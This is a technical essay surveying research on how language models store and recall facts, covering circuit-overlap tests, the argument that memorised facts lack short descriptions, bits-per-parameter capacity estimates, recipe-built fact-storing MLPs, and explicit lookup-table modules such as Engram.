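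The choice of method can affect the circuit found more than the choice of task. When Li and Subramani used two methods to find a circuit of heads and MLP layers for the same task, the results overlapped by only 0.23 on average. The circuits that one of these methods found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. We would therefore learn very little from comparing Jordan's circuit from one study with Ruth's from another.

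A decisive experiment would find the neurons behind each of many facts separately, using the same model and method. It would measure how much these neurons overlap for facts that share a subject, such as Jordan's sport and his birthplace, for facts that share a relation, such as Jordan's sport and Ruth's, and for unrelated facts. Repeated searches for the same fact would show how much overlap to expect when the mechanism is identical, and random sets of neurons from the same layers would show how much to expect by chance. Researchers would also have to measure neurons at the name separately from those at the end of the prompt, because shared extraction could otherwise hide differences in lookup.

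Because overlap is a poor guide to transfer, the main test should be to remove the neurons behind one fact and see which other facts the model can no longer recall. If lookup uses one mechanism for all athletes, removing the neurons at Jordan's name that matter for recalling his sport should also prevent the model from recalling Ruth's sport. If the removal damages grammar or arithmetic to a similar degree, the neurons may just be ones the model uses for many tasks. If Jordan has an entity cell, removing it should impair recall of his birthplace but not of Ruth's sport. If the model stores many facts in superposition, removing the neurons behind one fact should impair recall of that fact most and of many others slightly.

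So far, the main neuron-level evidence comes from facts that share a subject, either Jordan in Pythia or Obama in Qwen2.5-7B. Tests on facts that share a relation would also need to compare people with different answers. Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, so neurons that write "basketball" would matter for both even if the model looked up their names in separate ways.

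## Whether memorised facts can have a short description

Even if recall of Jordan's sport and Ruth's depended on exactly the same neurons, a full description of that shared mechanism might still have to list every athlete. After failing to explain the five MLP layers in Pythia, the researchers at Google DeepMind argue in the fourth post of their series that no better explanation could have existed for purely memorised facts.

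### The argument from memorisation

The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of feature. A microfeature, such as "is Michael Jordan", applies to a single example or a small cluster of closely related ones, while a macrofeature, such as "first name is George", applies to many examples. The researchers compare these to microstates and macrostates in statistical physics. A microstate gives the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas, while a macrostate gives only overall properties such as pressure.

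They illustrate the distinction with two sets of coloured points. In one, the colours form a checkerboard, so anyone who knows which square a new point falls in can predict its colour. In the other, they assigned the colours at random. Learning the random set is pure memorisation, meaning that past examples help with new ones only by showing how common each answer is. Likewise, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone work out Donovan Mitchell's team.

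The argument has four steps:

1. In a pure memorisation task, no macrofeature of the input helps to predict the answer. If one did, the task would allow some generalisation.
2. The intermediate states of a network that does the task can therefore represent only irrelevant macrofeatures, or mixtures of microfeatures that have no simpler meaning.
3. A circuit explanation breaks a computation into simple operations on meaningful intermediate states, so it has nothing to work with here.
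4. The only explanation left is to write out the answer for every input, which is the lookup table itself.

The five layers in Pythia do contain an irrelevant macrofeature, "first name is George", which stays readable throughout because each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing the name. But this doesn't explain how the model links George Brett to baseball. One can always describe a neuron as a mixture of microfeatures by listing its output for every athlete. When a task follows rules, this list may have a short summary, such as "there is a vertical edge on the left of the image". The researchers argue that no such summary exists when the answers are random.

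Nanda and colleagues also trained toy networks with one or two MLP layers to memorise random binary labels for pairs of integers, much as the athlete circuit maps pairs of names to sports. They had all the data and could generate more, so they avoided the athlete study's shortage of facts. The toy networks were no easier to interpret, and the researchers found neither sparse structure nor meaningful intermediate states. They left these experiments out of the post because the results were uniformly negative, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the search was.

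### Facts that partly follow a rule

Many real facts fall between rules and pure memorisation, a middle case that Google DeepMind calls "memorisation with rules of thumb". A rule gives the right answer much of the time, as with English plurals, and the model has to memorise the exceptions. Athletes' sports are partly like this, because some names are clues to the sport.

For athletes, the rules of thumb seem to save few bits. If the three sports are equally common, listing them for 1,500 athletes takes 1,500 × log₂ 3, or about 2,377 bits. The linear probe on the summed name tokens was right about half the time. If its mistakes were split equally between the other two sports, specifying each athlete's sport given the probe's guess would take 1.5 bits instead of 1.585, a saving of about 5% before counting the bits needed to describe the probe. The saving would be larger if the probe's predictions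 were much more certain for some names than others, but most of the list's bits would still be needed.

Facts can also predict one another. In another of Google DeepMind's examples, each point has a random colour and a shape, and blue points are nearly always circles and red points crosses. If colour predicts shape 90% of the time, storing both takes about 1.47 bits per point instead of 2. For athletes the link can be even stronger, since anyone who plays for the Chicago Bulls plays basketball. A model that has recalled a player's team can work out the sport from a rule about teams.

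Whether a fact is pure memorisation therefore depends on what the model has already computed. Google DeepMind sets this dependence aside by considering only the features available when lookup begins. But lookup in Pythia takes several layers, and the sport becomes gradually more readable across them, so later layers can use partial results from earlier ones. A partial result such as "probably a baseball player" has a clear meaning, even if the step that first produced it doesn't.

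A reader of the posts suggested that coincidences could serve as a less tidy kind of shortcut. For example, in Base64, a way of writing data as text, "VA==" stands for "T", which someone might remember by noticing that "VA" and "T" make VAT, the abbreviation for value added tax. If language models store facts this way, each fact might have its own explanation, and explaining them all could take longer than listing them.

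### A long table with a short procedure

The argument sets a minimum length for a description of a lookup table's contents, but not the same minimum for a description of the procedure that reads the table. For example, a program can find a name in an alphabetical list of 1,500 with at most 11 comparisons, by repeatedly halving the part of the list where the name could be. The program takes a few lines however long the list is.

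This program is also a counterexample to one step of Google DeepMind's argument, that a network has no need to represent irrelevant macrofeatures because they don't determine the answer. Partway through, the program's state might be "the name is in the first half of the alphabet". That macrofeature has no bearing on anyone's sport, but any explanation of the program has to include it, because such features can determine where the answer is stored. Memorised facts could therefore have a circuit with meaningful steps, though a trained network isn't guaranteed to use one.

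A circuit can also be readable without being short, for instance if it has one entity cell per person. Nanda and colleagues expect training to produce something dense and unreadable, because there are many ways to fit a list of facts and little reason to favour a readable one. This is a reasonable guess about what training tends to find, but it doesn't follow from the definition of memorisation.

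Google DeepMind suggests two other kinds of explanation. Researchers could look for structure in how the lookup is organised, even if its intermediate states mean nothing. For instance, each neuron might weakly and independently predict the sport, and the network might add up thousands of these predictions. But whenever an experiment rules out one such hypothesis, many similar ones remain, and these are often harder to test. Alternatively, researchers could ask why a model gives an answer rather than how, using influence functions to estimate how much each training example contributed to the answer.

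### How much the weights can hold

The five MLP layers hold about 262 million weights, while the sports they need to recall amount to 2,377 bits. Comparing the two requires knowing how many bits a weight can store in practice.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They drew most attributes at random, so no rule could predict them. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored, then divided by its number of parameters (the numbers learned in training). Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

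In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences of tokens, which rule out generalisation. They measured how much a model shortened an encoding of its training data. As they enlarged the dataset, the saving grew and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of a parameter's bits don't hold memorised data.

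Two newer measurements add to the range. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tests adapters, which are small sets of weights added to an already trained model.

| Study | What the model memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---:|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
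| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.5–3.8 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random tokens, in an adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B | at least 2 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier work as giving 2–4 bits, but the studies differ in data, training and method, so there is probably no single constant.

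Even at 0.8 bits per weight, Pythia's five layers could hold about 210 million bits, and the sports of the 1,500 athletes would take up about 0.001% of that. By the same count, a single neuron's 5,120 weights have enough capacity for the whole list, although one neuron couldn't recall it because it can only add more or less of one fixed vector. Lack of space therefore doesn't explain why so many neurons take part. A likelier reason is that they also store many other things.

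The 2,377 bits don't include the information needed to recognise the athletes. Allen-Zhu and Li's formula includes the names, at roughly log₂(N₀/N) bits each for N people drawn from N₀ possible names. With their 160 million possible names, the names of 1,500 people take about 16.7 bits each, or 25,000 bits in total, ten times as much as the sports. A circuit can do without these bits if it may output anything for names outside the list, but Pythia probably needs them because it also has to avoid assigning a sport to everyone else.

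The capacity results support part of the memorisation argument. The number of random facts a model can store grows roughly in proportion to its size, as expected if each fact needs its own share of the weights. But a capacity figure doesn't show how the facts are arranged. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, even models without MLP layers stored close to 2 bits per parameter, so attention weights can store facts too.

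Limited capacity can also lead a model to learn rules. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised details of individual passages until their capacity was full. With still more data, they stored less about each passage and learned more reusable patterns. A model near its capacity may therefore form shorter internal descriptions of facts that follow rules of thumb, but it cannot compress purely random facts.

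### Writing facts into weights by recipe

Some researchers instead choose an MLP's weights by a stated recipe so that it stores a given list of facts. When this works, the procedure has a short description by construction.

The linear associative memory for the four athletes was a recipe of this kind, and it worked perfectly because the names' vectors were perpendicular. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analysed the case where the vectors are random. Each stored pair then adds a small error to the others, but the errors mostly cancel. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 pairs, the right answer scores about 1 and a wrong one typically scores between −0.1 and 0.1, so the matrix can store ten times as many pairs as it has dimensions. In general, its capacity is nearly proportional to its number of weights.

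This result requires every input to have a different answer. That holds for matching countries to their capitals, but not for matching athletes to one of three sports. If many athletes share an answer, their errors add up on that answer, and capacity can fall to about the number of dimensions.

An MLP can reduce the errors with its nonlinear step. Nichani and colleagues give the first layer random weights and calculate the second layer from the facts, so that the output is approximately

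F(x) ≈ Σ v(i) · ⟨k(i), x⟩ᵖ

Here k(i) is the key for fact i, v(i) is its answer, and ⟨k(i), x⟩ measures how similar that key is to the input. Raising the similarity to the power p makes the memory more selective. With p = 3, the matching key has a similarity of 1 and keeps a weight of 1, while a key with a similarity of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.001.

They also proved that a one-layer transformer can answer every question in a simple recall task if it has enough attention weights or enough MLP weights. In this task, a subject and a relation appear among irrelevant tokens. During one stage of training a simplified version of the model, the answer depends only on the relation. Similarly, Ou and colleagues found that relation heads appear earlier in training than heads that extract attributes from the subject.

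Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, developed a more efficient recipe at Stanford:

1. Give each possible answer a short code, which is a random projection of a vector that the model would decode as that answer. The code's length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers, so going from a thousand answers to a million doubles it.
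2. Build an encoder that turns each key into the code for its answer. Half of its input weights are random and act as gates. The other half come from solving a system of linear equations, with one equation per fact for each number in the code.
3. Add a linear decoder that expands the code into a full vector, which has to score higher for the right answer than for any other.

The simplest encoder is close to a lookup table. Suppose the key for "Tim Duncan" has a 1 in position 2 for "Tim" and a −1 in position 5 for "Duncan". A ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so only the second gate opens. That gate multiplies the output of the second row of a weight matrix, which for this key is minus the weight in column 5 (the diagonal is zero). Setting that weight to minus the desired number makes the encoder output the desired number. "Tim Jordan" uses a different column and "Michael Duncan" a different row,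 so each pair of names has its own weight.

For well-separated answer vectors, the full construction needs a number of parameters proportional to K log V, where K is the number of facts and V the number of possible answers. No method's parameter count can grow more slowly if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. Answer vectors that lie close together require more parameters. Dugan and colleagues defined a measure of this crowding that predicted the required size well for both constructed and trained MLPs. In their tests, the construction used 5–150 times fewer parameters than the one by Nichani and colleagues.

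### Whether trained models use such a recipe

Trained MLPs needed about 20 times fewer parameters than the construction by Dugan and colleagues. The gap shrank to about four times when they trained the encoder and decoder separately instead of calculating the weights. The two-part design may therefore be less wasteful than the calculated weights, but trained MLPs also have some advantage that the design lacks. In both kinds of network, the number of parameters needed grows in the same way with the number of facts. This is weak evidence for a common mechanism, since any sufficiently efficient method would scale that way.

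In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues also had to alter the transformer before it would use their MLPs. They removed the residual connections so that information couldn't bypass the MLP, and fixed some of the attention weights so that attention couldn't store the facts. In an ordinary language model, information can bypass the MLP and attention can store facts.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) narrowed the gap with a newer recipe in *MLPs are Hebbians*. An MLP built this way needs 6–10 times as many parameters as a trained one when it stands alone, and at most three times as many inside a one-layer transformer. In the transformer, the right answer has to score clearly higher than the others, because attention passes on a slightly noisy version of the key. The researchers could also replace the whole MLP with one that stored a revised set of facts. When they changed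 10% of the facts, this method scored 0.999 on a standard measure of editing, compared with 0.550 for the best existing method.

They also prove that any MLP meeting certain conditions is exactly equal to a memory that compares the input with stored examples and adds up its outputs for them, weighted by similarity. This theorem provides limited information about trained models. The measure of similarity comes from the MLP's own neurons, so using the formula requires all of their input weights. The theorem also applies equally to an MLP that has learned a rule for addition. Finally, it requires at least as many examples as the layer has neurons, so 1,500 athletes would be too few for one of Pythia's MLP layers.

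Garcia and colleagues say their analysis is currently limited to constructed MLPs in a single-layer transformer. In Pythia, the lookup runs through several MLP layers that depend on one another. The constructions show that a short recipe can store facts at close to the best possible rate, contrary to the claim that efficient storage must be beyond description. Yet their random gates would look meaningless to anyone who examined the neurons without knowing the recipe. A trained model's code and data are also a short recipe of a sort, but nobody considers them an explanation of how the model recalls a fact. To be useful, a recipe would have to let researchers predict something about the trained model, such as which athletes it confuses or which facts it can't recall when they remove a certain neuron.

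### Recall as a feature that triggers stored weights

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* gives a philosophical account of what such a procedure might be, distinguishing between combining features and recalling them. An image model combines features when it detects a circle from many edges, and the weights specify the pattern to look for. In recall, an active feature such as "is Michael Jordan" activates others, such as "plays basketball", and the weights contain the information retrieved.

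Both descriptions fit any matrix multiplication, because calculating each output as a combination of all the inputs gives the same result as adding up one stored vector per input. The paper therefore suggests an empirical test, which is to divide each output feature's largest input weight by the sum of all its input weights, ignoring signs. Weights of 9, 0.5 and 0.5 give a ratio of 0.9, which suggests recall, while ten equal weights give 0.1, which suggests combination.

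Nobody has yet reported applying this test to a trained model, and doing so would first require a reliable way to separate the model's features. The ratio would also be misleadingly low for the "plays basketball" feature if hundreds of players each activate it through their own weight, since every case is still a simple recall. Even if the test succeeded and each link from a person to an attribute were readable, the description would still need one link per fact.

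### The case for leaving the lookup as a black box

Nanda and colleagues suggest treating the early layers as a table of names, which leaves the lookup itself unexplained. They expect most of the computation that matters for practical questions, including safety, to happen in middle and late layers. Text before an athlete's name also has little effect on the early layers' output at the name, so these layers can do little with the name except add facts about it. Knowing which facts they add would then cover nearly everything of interest.

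The proposal only requires that the facts be readable once the model has looked them up, so it doesn't depend on the memorisation argument being right. The evidence that they are readable is good for common relations such as sports, but weaker for relations such as a person's father, where linear maps mostly fail.

The main objection is that researchers might not notice facts they haven't thought to look for. A probe for sports detects only sports. Facts stored in the weights also don't show up in the model's activity until a prompt triggers them. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that without understanding the mechanism, it may be hard to verify that researchers have found every fact the early layers add. They reply that researchers can test this on representative text by checking how much of the model's performance the known facts account for.

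That check works for common facts but could easily miss rare ones. Suppose a fact comes up once in ten million tokens, and leaving it out raises the loss on that token by 10. The average loss rises by one millionth, which is far too little to notice. Missing a trivial fact is harmless, but some rare facts can be important.

A reader of the posts pointed out that models can often reproduce canary strings, which are unique random strings that people put in datasets to detect whether a model has trained on them. These are a harder case because they have no subject or attributes to probe for. The same reader hoped that researchers could still recognise the circuits behind a dangerous capability without knowing all the facts those circuits use. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the capability is reasoning that uses facts, rather than the facts themselves.

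### Giving a model an explicit lookup table

Developers can also build the lookup into the model as a separate module. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe such a module, Engram, developed at DeepSeek and Peking University. They argue that ordinary transformers waste several early layers rebuilding what amounts to a fixed table of names and phrases.

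At each token, Engram applies eight fixed hash functions to the last two tokens and to the last three. Each hash gives the number of a row in a table of trained vectors. The module joins the 16 retrieved vectors and compares the result with the residual stream to set a gate, which controls how much of the result is added. The gate can close if the retrieved vector doesn't fit the context, for instance because two phrases share a row. In the visualised examples, the gates opened strongly at the ends of names such as "Alexander the Great" and stock phrases such as "By the way".

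Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, one without a table and one with 5.7 billion of its parameters in an Engram table. The table raised the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 48.8 to 50.7, but on PopQA only from 19.2 to 19.4. The score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, rose more, from 50.9 to 55.9. The researchers suggest that the table frees early layers for other work. At the ends of names, the vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the other model.

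When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table, the trained model kept only 29–44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. They conclude that Engram is the main store of the model's facts. Another possible explanation is that the rest of the model never learned to recognise names well because the table did it. Removing the table would then block access to facts stored in later layers, much as suppressing an entity cell might. The researchers also acknowledge that switching off the table could distort the results, because the model never trained without it.

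Other developers have adopted similar designs. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers in the same two positions as the 26.7-billion-parameter model. *NGM* (2026) describes a similar hashed table in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

Part of the lookup in these models follows a procedure that can be stated exactly. Given "Tim Duncan", a researcher can calculate, before running the model, which rows it will read. Describing the contents of the table still takes 5.7 billion parameters, and each row is a trained vector that needs interpreting. The table also has no list of the names it covers. Its compressed vocabulary of about 99,000 tokens allows nearly 10 billion pairs and almost 10¹⁵ triples, many of which share rows. Researchers can check any name they think of, but they can't work backwards from a row to the name that gave it its contents.
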